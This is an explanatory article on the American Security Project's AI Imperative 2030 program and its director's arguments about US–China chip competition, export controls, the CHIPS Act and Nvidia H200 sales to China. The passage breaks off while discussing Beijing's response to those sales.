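# The American Security Project on US–China Technology Competition, Semiconductors and Export Controls

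## Who speaks for the American Security Project on China and chips, and why does it treat AI as a security contest?

The American Security Project (ASP) is a non-partisan think tank in Washington that works on national security. John Kerry, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican, founded it in 2006, when both were senators; Kerry later became secretary of state and Hagel secretary of defense. ASP's agenda is broad, running from climate change, energy and nuclear security to obesity among military recruits. Since January 2025 ASP has also run a program on artificial intelligence, AI Imperative 2030, which holds a slightly unusual place in the American debate over China. The program's staff describe AI as a field of military rivalry. Yet they want the United States to compete mainly by investing at home and spreading its technology abroad, and to keep export controls narrow. (Export controls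 are government rules that require a license for, or forbid, sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or users.)

### The program, its director and its money

ASP named Courtney Manning as the program's first director on December 19, 2024, in *Courtney Manning Appointed As Inaugural Director of ASP's AI Imperative 2030* (2024). Manning, whose degrees are in international relations and security policy, had joined ASP the year before and had led its research on military recruiting and on technology competition with China. David Wade, formerly Kerry's chief of staff at the State Department, is the program's senior advisor and sits on ASP's board. ASP's *Board of Directors* also lists Hagel, Democratic congressman Don Beyer, and many retired generals and admirals.

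OpenAI helps pay for the program. An ASP spokesperson confirmed this to Fox News Digital shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, in a story that survives in the Mammoth Times as *Sam Altman's OpenAI backing initiative headed by several anti-Trump staff*. The spokesperson called OpenAI "one of many donors" and said that independent experts help ASP keep a balance of opinions, but did not say how much OpenAI gave or name any other donor. OpenAI would clearly benefit from some of the program's recommendations, such as investment in American AI. It would less obviously benefit from American firms selling chips to its Chinese rivals, so the funding alone does not explain ASP's position on trade.

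Before 2025 ASP seems to have published nothing devoted to semiconductors or to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funds domestic chip factories and research and restricts recipients' expansion in China. The nearest thing is a 2023 report by Manning on Chinese military AI, which heads the list of relevant publications:

- October 17, 2023: Manning's *Code War* (2023), on how American AI reaches China's army and security services.
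- January 2025: *U.S. Firms and China's Data Regime*, a briefing note on what companies operating in China must share with the state.
- April 2025: Manning's report on industrial controls, ASP's umbrella term for export controls, tariffs, investment screening and conditions on subsidies.
- May 2, 2025: Manning's *AI Arms Race 01* (2025), a newsletter subtitled "Why Is AI a National Security Imperative?"
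- June 25, 2025: a brief on Chinese censorship and propaganda in the answers of American language models.
- July 31, 2025: *Huawei and Hyperscalers*, on the contest to supply cloud computing, with a companion map of governments' cloud partnerships.
- October 9, 2025: *Cloud of War*, on AI-assisted cyberattacks against American infrastructure.
- December 17, 2025: ASP's *The AI Threat Transparency Gap*, on risk reporting by American and Chinese AI companies.
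- December 22, 2025: Manning's *AI Arms Race 02* (2025), a call for "targeted and precise" controls.
- June 23, 2026: ASP's *Securing the Stack* (2026), on the security of data centers.

Manning's name is on most of this work, so it takes some care to separate the director's opinions from the institution's. ASP posts *Code War* and the newsletters under Manning's byline, and the last report on the list under the program's. The newsletters are signed opinion, but the program's head publishes them on the program's own site, and in the second one Manning described the April 2025 report as what readers may see as the program's "manifesto". Manning's Bluesky profile, by contrast, includes the line "Views are my own". The appointment notice also promised a council of experts from several disciplines. An undated version of the web page for ASP's *AI National Security Council* has a slogan and the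 words "coming soon" where the members would be listed.

### Chips and the rules on selling them

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, most of which can run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw images on screens, do these calculations far faster than ordinary processors, and developers connect thousands of them in data centers. People in the field call this processing power "compute". A country without good chips can still do AI research, but it will train fewer and smaller models and serve fewer users.

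Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its GPUs but contracts the manufacturing out to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), as the Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* explains. Chip factories need machines from a handful of toolmakers. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States.

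The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for commercial goods and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes its main instruments. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and a separate Entity List of foreign companies and organizations that need special permission to buy. It can also claim authority over chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. The first Trump administration used these powers mostly against named Chinese companies such as Huawei.

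In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further and restricted whole categories of technology for China as a country. According to CSIS's *Seismic Shift*, the rules aimed to cut China off from advanced AI chips, the American software used to design them, and the American machines used to make them.

A rule of this kind needs a technical threshold, and companies design chips to stay below it. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, Nvidia slowed the connection between chips to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. In 2023 BIS restricted those chips too, with a rule based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. Nvidia then brought out the H20. The second Trump administration first required a license for the H20 and then, in August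 2025, approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. Manning later defended selling China a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200.

Such rules draw on the wider idea of "compute governance", which is that governments can monitor, allocate or restrict AI development through chips and data centers. Chips are easier to control than algorithms or data because they are physical objects from few suppliers and can't be easily copied. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that the United States and a few close allies can influence who builds advanced AI because they hold most of the chip supply. The most ambitious American attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS sorted countries into three tiers and, for the large middle tier, limited how much computing power each company could install in each country. The Trump administration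 rescinded the rule within months.

### The case for treating AI as a security matter

In the May 2025 newsletter, Manning asked which national security aims could justify industrial controls, and thought economic growth could not. Manning's answer rests on three premises.

The first is that AI will change military power. Manning argued that if China overtakes the United States in computing power, energy, AI hardware and software, and weapons, the Chinese Communist Party could overcome American and allied defenses, compromise critical infrastructure and tip the global balance toward authoritarian rule. He attached no probability to this conditional claim, and the newsletter offers little evidence for it. The earlier report *Code War* offers more, but its quality is uneven. It cites a useful if dated estimate that the Chinese army spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion on AI in 2020,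 against $800 million to $1.3 billion at the Pentagon. It also compares the roughly 40 factors a person weighs in a decision with the 175 billion parameters of an early GPT model. That comparison is not evidence about military command, because parameters are numbers a model learns in training, not considerations it weighs. Manning conceded in the report that processing speed is not a measure of reasoning ability, and that nobody knows how well AI would serve a Chinese army that has never fought a modern combined-arms operation.

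How far China trails the United States in AI depends on the measure. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same month, *Red Lines* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. The gap in computing power is much larger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Worry about China's models is therefore reasonable, but the worry about computing power is, for now, that the United States could lose a large lead.

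Manning's second premise is that civilian technology in China does not stay civilian. Military-civil fusion, which ASP's texts often call "civil-military fusion", is China's policy of making civilian technology and research available to its armed forces. The newsletter mostly takes the policy for granted, and the argument is again in *Code War*. Foreign technology companies in China must often work with local partners, many of them state-owned, and the state requires its own enterprises to support its security institutions. Manning traced such links for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In one case, VNET, which runs Microsoft's cloud service in China, repeatedly rearranged its ownership as Beijing tightened the rules on foreign control, but regulators eventually gained broad powers to review its operations anyway.

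The core of Manning's argument is well supported. The Congressional Research Service also reports that Chinese policy blurs the line between military and civilian bodies, and that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. But Manning overstated the point in places. *Code War* says Chinese law requires all data stored in the country to be transferred to the Party. The statutes oblige companies to keep certain data in China and to cooperate when security agencies ask for it, which is still worrying. The report also says that American defense contractors design nearly all of the Chinese military's AI chips, and infers that this gives China indirect access to American military expertise. But a commercial chip gives its buyer processing power, and it is hard to see how it would also provide military expertise.

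The third premise concerns safety, and Manning states it the most confidently. Manning wrote that Chinese companies show "little to no regard" for technical safeguards, and that China has no equivalent of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that then tested advanced models, or of the consortium attached to it. Manning also argued that Chinese officials answer to no electorate if something goes badly wrong.

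ASP's own later research supports part of this. *The AI Threat Transparency Gap* reviewed thirty AI companies in the two countries and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks from their products. This is weaker evidence about safety than about openness, because a company can test carefully without publishing anything, or release a dangerous product despite publishing a good report. Counting voluntary public reports also tends to make Chinese companies look worse than they are, because they deal with their regulators largely out of public view. American companies still disclosed fairly little in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) credits Anthropic with one comprehensive report on misuse of its models, and quotes Google DeepMind as saying only that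 it "aims to" tell the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

The claim that China lacks equivalent bodies was already doubtful when Manning made it. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions had launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network without regulatory powers, so it can fairly be called a weak equivalent. China also has binding rules. Since August 2023 companies whose public chatbots could sway opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, although much of what the assessors look for is political content. Manning knew about the early rules. *Code War* lists them among China's advantages, as a head start in setting global norms, while noting that state-sponsored bodies are exempt.

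American policy has shifted too. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and turned it toward competitiveness. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds a similar defect in both governments, where expertise in testing models and the authority to act often belong to different people. The third premise therefore holds only in a narrower form than the newsletter's, which is that American companies disclose more and American voters can remove officials who fail them.

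The newsletter describes the contest as one of "visionaries, humanitarians, whistleblowers, and ethicists" against Party functionaries. Speaking personally, Manning has been less flattering about American industry. In an October 2025 Bluesky post, Manning (2025) asked why AI startups rush to market without thorough safety plans and answered, "Money, duh." In the same post, Manning complained that talk of AI safety often lacks precision and argued that demonstrable near-term threats matter more than hypothetical catastrophes.

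From these premises Manning concluded that American leadership in AI is a national security imperative. The conclusion is reasonable if all three premises hold, but it is compatible with many policies, including denying China every advanced chip. The newsletter's wording even leans toward denial. ASP's website refers to winning "the AI race", whereas Manning wrote of an "arms race" and introduced the series as a guide to a "geostrategic war over critical technologies". A country may profit from selling to its rival in an ordinary technology race, but in an arms race the rival's gain is a loss, so the natural policy is to sell it nothing useful.

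Manning was once closer to that policy. *Code War* called targeted controls "insufficient", because any American partnership in China could end up serving its military, and urged Congress to keep defense contractors out of China's critical technology sector. It also warned that broad controls could provoke retaliation and cut off supplies. By 2025, the second concern outweighed the first for Manning, who wrote in the May newsletter that regulation cannot win the United States world leadership in AI but could certainly lose it. This claim is economic, and none of the three security premises supports it.

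## Why does ASP think broad trade controls and subsidies can weaken American technology?

The economic claim behind ASP's position comes from a paper that Manning published in two versions in the spring of 2025. *Targeted and Precise?*, a brief that ASP posted on April 10, is about AI and concludes that building infrastructure and spreading American AI abroad would do far more for American aims than industrial controls. The longer version is a chapter in a collection from the New Lines Institute, another Washington think tank, and covers "critical technology" in general, including quantum computing. The institute's online summary, *‘Targeted and Precise’*, lists Manning as a guest contributor and attributes the views to the author alone.

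The paper and the chapter make the same case, and the paper's central sentence, which Manning quoted in December 2025, is almost identical to the chapter's. That sentence defines "winning" the technology race as gaining dominance over investments that yield benefits in both war and peace, and then using them for the public good at home and for influence abroad. The definition does not include slowing China's growth. Manning gave industrial policy four goals: to maximize the national return on investment, to align the benefits with the public interest, to keep adversaries from exploiting American technology, and to further foreign policy. In effect, Manning objects that Washington protects American technology in ways that reduce the return on it.

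The chapter still says that the danger of stagnation requires "unprecedented government intervention", but ends by calling for "limited industrial policy". These positions are consistent only if most of the intervention is spending. In the May 2025 newsletter, Manning wrote that "only incentives drive innovation", while controls serve as deterrents and guardrails, but added that excessive subsidies and tax breaks also distort markets. On this view, controls should be "targeted and precise", have clear targets and objectives, and cover only technologies with "significant and understood military applications". The chapter's conclusion adds that controls should expire and claims a "scientific consensus" for this, but the endnote cites only one International Monetary Fund (IMF) blog post about trade balances.

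### Five ways to do damage

According to Manning, American technology companies kept the profitable design work but moved manufacturing abroad to save on labor, which left the country dependent on foreign suppliers. The first Trump administration responded with tariffs meant to bring factories home, but Manning argues that companies facing tariffs rarely build replacement plants in the United States. Instead, they shrink or move to another low-cost country. Foreign partners leave even more readily, taking jobs and tax revenue with them. Other governments then raise their own tariffs, and companies that face less competition at home charge more and innovate less.

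Manning's main evidence is a Harvard Kennedy School study, which supposedly found that most American companies affected by the 2018–2019 tariffs downsized or moved to Latin America or the Indo-Pacific. The endnote cites *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2024), a working paper with four authors, one of them at Harvard. The paper used each area's mix of industries to estimate its exposure to the tariffs, and compared changes in jobs, earnings and votes. Its main results do not include the relocation Manning described. It found that American import tariffs neither raised nor lowered employment, while foreign retaliation led to some job losses, notably in farming. Sales in the protected industries rose, mostly because of higher prices and greater use of capital, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies refused to invest at home.

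*Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026), a later version with data up to 2023, still found no gain in jobs or earnings, although the harm from retaliation had faded. The research therefore supports Manning's broader point that tariffs did not bring jobs back, but not the claim about companies leaving.

Manning, citing a December 2024 Harvard Business Review article, also wrote that the first Trump tariffs reduced American economic well-being by 3%. That figure is almost certainly too high, since 3% of the American economy was then more than $600 billion a year, and Autor and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, describe the welfare loss as modest.

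Manning argued that broad rules create regulatory ambiguity. They take more money and staff to enforce, and because advanced products have long supply chains, a rule that covers many of them becomes unwieldy and vague. Companies that can't tell what is legal hold back. The evidence is from China, where nearly 60% of American information technology businesses in one survey had considered closing or shrinking their operations because Chinese rules left key terms undefined. Manning acknowledged that Beijing is vague on purpose, while American rules are unclear because several agencies share the work, but expected the American rules to cause the same loss of confidence.

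However, a broad rule can be precise. The 2022 chip thresholds were clear enough for Nvidia to design chips that stayed below them. Frequent policy changes later provided better evidence for Manning's point. CEPA's *US Chips and China a Confusing Cocktail* describes how the Trump administration began case-by-case licensing of some AI chips for China in January 2026, then put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips weeks later. Around the same time, the administration licensed TSMC to ship American chipmaking tools to its plants in China.

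Vendor lock-in has more to do with subsidies and government purchasing than with trade, which may be why Manning left it out of the chapter's opening list of "four" warning signs. When Washington relies on a few favored companies, its agencies run on the same software as billions of consumers, and one flaw can expose many agencies to attack at once. Older companies also tend to neglect their large stock of aging code, which is expensive to protect and no longer earns money. The government has little power to make them protect it because it has few other suppliers.

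Manning's example is "the 2023 SolarWinds hack", but that intrusion became public in December 2020. Manning seems to have confused it with the theft of American officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud, which was disclosed in July 2023, the same month as the ProPublica article cited in the endnote. Customers on cheaper plans lacked the logs needed to detect that theft. Neither case concerns export controls, though both illustrate the danger of shared software.

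Manning's argument about bureaucratic bloat is that compliance costs fall unevenly. Large companies can absorb the cost of a new rule and sometimes help write it, while small competitors struggle, and a scrupulous company pays more than one that does the minimum. Large companies also gain an undeserved reputation for ethical conduct, which helps them win government contracts, and they then pass their compliance costs on to taxpayers. BIS and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies, also take on more work than they can handle. This reasoning applies better to AI regulation in general than to chip controls, which directly burden mainly a handful of very large sellers.

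The last risk is that both sides keep escalating. Manning argued that Beijing usually answers American trade penalties with retaliation rather than concessions. Politicians in Washington justify each new restriction on national security grounds, so they describe a greater threat as the restrictions grow, and measures meant to deter China may provoke it instead. Decoupling also pushes China closer to Russia and North Korea and deprives the United States of leverage it could use in a later crisis.

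Events soon supported this prediction. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* recounts that China answered the American tariffs of April 2, 2025 by restricting exports of several rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend AI chip, China stopped rare earth exports to every country. Washington responded with new export restrictions. But according to Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, the rare earth controls frightened the Trump administration into a détente over technology. Bresnick worries that Washington is giving up a long-term advantage for short-term stability. Retaliation is clearly a drawback of trade restrictions, but a government that always backs down to avoid it encourages its rival to make more threats.

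### The CHIPS Act as a test

The CHIPS and Science Act is a good test of these views because it combines subsidies with restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), Congress provided $39 billion for chip factories and created a tax credit worth 25% of the investment, which it raised to 35% in 2025.

Manning prefers such incentives to penalties, because penalties need costly enforcement and oversight. (The source for this is a 2003 article in *The Electricity Journal*, so its bearing on chips is uncertain.) But Manning doubts that the revived industry could be profitable without continued subsidies. Unless companies modernize and automate, they will move production abroad again or raise their prices once the government reduces the subsidies or adds conditions.

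The act already came with conditions. Companies seeking more than $150 million had to submit childcare plans for their workers. Manning approved of this as a way to make public money serve the public, although the same chapter recommends that social objectives in industrial policy be limited and temporary. Recipients also may not expand manufacturing in China for at least ten years. Manning counted this among restrictions that aim to be narrow, but thought them extremely difficult to enforce when companies work through foreign subsidiaries and intermediaries. One advantage of the limit over an ordinary export control is that a company can avoid it by declining the money.

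By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans. Another 12 companies with preliminary agreements were still waiting for a final award in June 2026. Several of the largest factories have changed their schedules:

| Factory | First planned start | Later date | Main reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first plant | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled installers |
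| TSMC, Arizona, second plant | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain funding, then demand for AI chips |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Possibly the wait for federal money |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labor and supplies |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |

The contrast between TSMC and Intel fits Manning's argument fairly well. Both companies won large subsidies, which can pay for factories but don't provide customers. TSMC brought its second plant forward because customers wanted AI chips, while Intel said in July 2025 that it might cancel its Ohio project if it couldn't find more customers.

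Intel's case also illustrates Manning's warning about favored companies. In August 2025 the government agreed to turn $8.9 billion of Intel's funding into a 9.9% stake in the company, and released Intel from the construction milestones in its original award. The government now has a financial interest in one chipmaker's success but less say over what Intel builds.

Staffing is also a problem. Manning wrote that 58% of new jobs in chip manufacturing would go unfilled by 2030 unless training programs grew. The Congressional Research Service gives the same percentage, or 67,000 jobs, but for chip design and manufacturing combined. The projection comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members benefit from publicly funded training.

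*Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* (Scissors, 2025) takes a more favorable view. Scissors, a specialist on China's economy at the American Enterprise Institute, usually distrusts industrial policy but calls the act "unambiguously successful in boosting private investment". Private construction for computers and electronics grew tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion, and TSMC's first Arizona plant has production yields similar to those of its plants in Taiwan. Comparing conditions before and after the law can't show how much of this it caused. However, the Congressional Research Service cites 2026 research that found chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill, so the prospect of subsidies probably did influence them.

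Scissors is harsher than Manning about social conditions, arguing that provisions to diversify the workforce raise costs and weaken the security case for the spending, although their effect on CHIPS was minor. Scissors and Manning both dislike broad tariffs and warn against government picking winners. They disagree about China. Scissors argues that a subsidized American industry needs protection from subsidized Chinese competitors. He would put tariffs or quotas on China's simpler chips, gradually raise taxes on companies that use Chinese suppliers in strategic sectors, and let reliable allies sell freely. He partly answers the objection that this invites retaliation by pointing out that China's predatory behavior in rare earths dates to a 2010 dispute with Japan, long before the American trade war.

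Manning's doubt about what happens after subsidies end has not yet been tested. Fiscal year 2026 was the last with CHIPS money for factories, and as of July 2026 the tax credit covered only projects that start construction before December 31, 2026. The last milestones in the existing awards run to 2033. The current market will also make the results look better than they are, since global chip sales in March 2026 were 79% higher than a year earlier.

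### What Manning would do instead

The chapter makes five recommendations:

- Diversify investment. Washington should place small bets on many companies, including those outside the largest six, even if short-term returns are lower. It should also persuade allies to move investment from China to North America and Europe.
- Promote the diffusion of American technology. A federal export strategy for important regions would give developing countries an alternative to China's Digital Silk Road, its program of digital infrastructure abroad. Where technology is too sensitive or expensive to export, farm goods could build the relationship first.
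- Streamline trade policy. The government should add new restrictions sparingly and give each one a clearly defined target.
- Build public expertise. Agencies should hire technologists, publish open data sets and fund open-source software, as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency does.
- Impose costs on China multilaterally, through bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and coalitions of allies.

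Manning would keep some controls. According to the chapter, end-user restrictions, which forbid sales to particular buyers, are necessary for military and some dual-use technology, and the most advanced defense technology must not reach Beijing.

Manning's recommendation on multilateral action is also tougher than it sounds. Manning wanted the United States to share more intelligence about its export rulings with close partners, including the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and to ask them to adopt similar measures. Many supporters of chip controls want the same thing. *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease, 2025) revisits a 2023 argument that allied cooperation is vital to targeted controls on advanced chips. The United States already needed the Dutch government's help to stop ASML selling its best machines to China.

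The WTO is a weaker part of the plan. Manning credited China with a surprisingly good record of complying with WTO rulings, but noted that Washington has disabled the appeals process by blocking the appointment of judges. Even with a working appeals process, the WTO rules on unfair tariffs and subsidies and can't organize allies to withhold chips.

### Do lessons about tariffs apply to chips?

Most of Manning's economic evidence concerns tariffs, while the fiercest dispute over AI policy concerns export controls. A tariff taxes imports, usually to help domestic producers, so it is fair to judge it by jobs, prices and investment. An export control takes customers away from domestic producers to deny something to a foreign buyer. It could cost American companies a lot of money and still succeed if it kept China's army or its AI developers far enough behind. Autor's results are therefore almost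 no help in judging whether chip controls work. Manning's points about retaliation and strained enforcement are more relevant to chip controls, because they apply to any trade restriction.

In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, a debate published by CSIS, Macchiavelli reports 2024 research on American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The American companies' revenue, profits and market value fell because they could not easily find other buyers. This supports Manning's general worry, although lower profits do not prove that the companies innovated less. The findings also complicate the case for "targeted and precise" controls, because even the narrow kind that Manning accepts, applied to listed Chinese companies such as Huawei, cost American companies money.

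In the same debate, two CSIS experts, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, gave what is probably the strongest reply to Macchiavelli and to critics like Manning. They conceded that controls lose American companies sales, but argued that those companies' position relative to their rivals is what matters. Without controls, they said, China would reach the frontier sooner and then displace American products worldwide, which would cost far more than the missed exports. They argued that smuggling does not prove the controls useless, since Chinese AI developers pay double the market price for smuggled chips. They also said that controls did not create China's drive for self-sufficiency, which was official policy years earlier. Like Manning, they accepted that buying time is worthwhile only if the United States uses it to invest and innovate.

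Others go further. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls preserve America's economic advantages as well as its security. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* argues that any advanced AI chip sold to China must count as support for its military. That position follows quite naturally from military-civil fusion, which Manning takes seriously. An end-user control works only if officials can tell a military buyer from a civilian one, and Manning's work, going back to *Code War*, suggests that in China they often can't. Banning sales of a type of chip to the whole country avoids that problem but also blocks many harmless sales.

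Manning's main objection, in the December 2025 newsletter, is that the American government "was not designed for" broad controls, which require "expansive bureaucratic oversight", endless pursuit of workarounds and lasting public spending to police supply chains that will leak anyway. Manning also argues that companies that cannot compete abroad lose scale, and that the country gives up long-term strength for "the illusion of control". Manning would let American companies make sales that pose no clear threat to national security, and applied that test to Nvidia's H200.

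The point about capacity is serious, because BIS struggles to check where chips end up. But it also counts against narrow controls, since investigating individual buyers and their subsidiaries takes more work per sale than refusing every sale. Nor does it answer Girishankar and Borman's central claim, because controls can slow China down even if some chips get through. The newsletter doesn't estimate how long the chip controls have delayed China or how valuable that delay is.

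## Why did ASP's AI director defend selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China?

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. A few weeks earlier, he had refused to let Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest line of chips. The H200 came out in 2024 and belongs to the previous line, Hopper, but it was the strongest AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. The White House's reasoning was largely commercial. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan summed it up as "Winning the AI race = market share", a slogan that AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes and criticizes.

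Manning defended the decision in the second AI Arms Race newsletter, "Let's Bring Back 'Targeted and Precise'—And Mean It". ASP's site dates the newsletter December 22, but it was probably written somewhat earlier, since Manning called the decision "the news of the week". Manning expected American chips to displace some Chinese ones in the commercial market and to give the United States more influence over the technology behind Chinese AI. Manning also expected the government to earn money from sales instead of spending millions to prevent them.

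Manning called these "fair tradeoffs", provided that the sales did not let China's military and intelligence agencies do anything they could not do otherwise. Manning wanted the government "to know for sure" about this before it decided. To test the condition, the newsletter contains one-paragraph answers to three questions, about the chip's sophistication, the volume of sales and Beijing's willingness to buy, with hardly any figures.

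Nobody outside the government yet knew the terms of the licenses. They came on January 15, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had presumed that it would refuse such applications, and now it would judge each one on its merits, under these conditions among others:

- The exporter may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States.
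- Chinese orders must not delay American ones or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must not be a military user and must screen its own customers.

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government can collect its share as a 25% tariff. The conditions are fairly close to the narrow controls that Manning favors. But they cancel one of the expected benefits, because officials have to investigate every buyer. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

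### What the H200 can do

BIS compares AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by length puts different chips on one scale. TPP counts only "dense" operations, not the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros.

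Epoch AI, a research group, puts Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,000 × 8, or 8,000. Nvidia's H100 is about twice as fast, and the H200 uses the same logic die (the piece of silicon that does the calculating), so the H200's TPP is about 16,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the older H20's figure only as a ratio to the H200's. The figure for Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, also comes from a comparison, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports chip controls.

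| Chip | Calculation | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Less than a sixth of the H200 | Under 2,700 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 × 8 | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | H200 is about 32% higher | About 12,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | About 2,000 × 8 | About 16,000 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 |

BIS set its limit for case-by-case review at 21,000, which makes the H200 eligible and excludes Blackwell. Huawei's newest chip scores lower than its predecessor, probably because Huawei chose smaller dies that Chinese factories can make with fewer defects. The H200's lead is much smaller in memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between a chip and its memory. Bandwidth often matters more for running a finished model than for training one. A version of the Ascend 950 due in late 2026 has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, against about 4.8 for the H200. Nvidia's advantage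 is larger in practice than in the specifications because Huawei's software is less mature. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100.

### The army's needs

Manning thought the H200 would not let China's army do anything new, because the security services already have stocks of American chips, older systems they can connect in clusters, and Chinese substitutes of roughly A100 or H100 class. His point about the substitutes is doubtful. One of them, the 910C, comes near the H100 only on paper, and a teardown that Epoch AI cites found Taiwanese logic dies and South Korean memory inside it.

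A bigger problem is that Manning names no military task and doesn't estimate how much computing power one would need. Analyzing satellite images probably takes far fewer chips than training a leading language model, for example, and the army may well have enough for that kind of work. Other uses depend on the best models available. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, told senators that Anthropic's Mythos model was a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyber operations. Manning accepted that the H200 has advantages for "commercial AI workloads". If military-civil fusion works as *Code War* describes, China's army can use whatever models those workloads produce.

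There is also some sign that the Chinese army wants more chips than it has. Feith cited a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the army had bought servers from Super Micro, an American server maker. The report doesn't show what they wanted the servers for, but the purchases would be surprising if the army already had all the chips it could use.

Manning's answer about volume seems to rest on a misreading. Manning wrote that memory had been China's main bottleneck, but that research from the firm SemiAnalysis showed there was no longer any limit on how many dies SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could produce. Manning said commercial demand was therefore covered, and the needs of the army and intelligence services "have been long met". The likely source is *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, in which Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

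An AI chip needs a logic die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die and supply it with data. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity to make the logic dies by the end of 2025, but HBM was the bottleneck. China had bought most of its HBM abroad before American controls took effect in December 2024. Samsung alone shipped China 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline.

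China's total of 13 million memory stacks was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips, which use about eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for at most 300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips with enough memory.

That forecast now looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Half of them use a slower kind of memory that is easier to get, about 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 use HBM made in China. So Huawei has partly worked around the shortage by accepting lower performance. Its 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's equals 23 million.

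Imported H200s come with their memory already attached, so they would relieve the shortage that Manning thought was over. Manning's conclusion about the army could still be right, because an army that gets scarce chips first may have enough even when companies don't. But Manning also assumed that civilian and military users can use the same chips interchangeably. If they can, every H200 that a civilian company buys can free a Huawei chip for the army, and a license condition that excludes military buyers achieves little.

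### Beijing's refusal

Manning made a stronger case about how Beijing would react, arguing that China would not trade self-reliance for H200s, was already planning to limit access to them, and had ordered data centers to remove foreign chips. Manning therefore called the idea of American chips flooding the Chinese market "a fallacy". IFP, by contrast, expected Chinese companies to want H200s in significant volumes because China had no competing chip, and McGuire worked through a scenario in which Nvidia sold 3 million of them in 2026.

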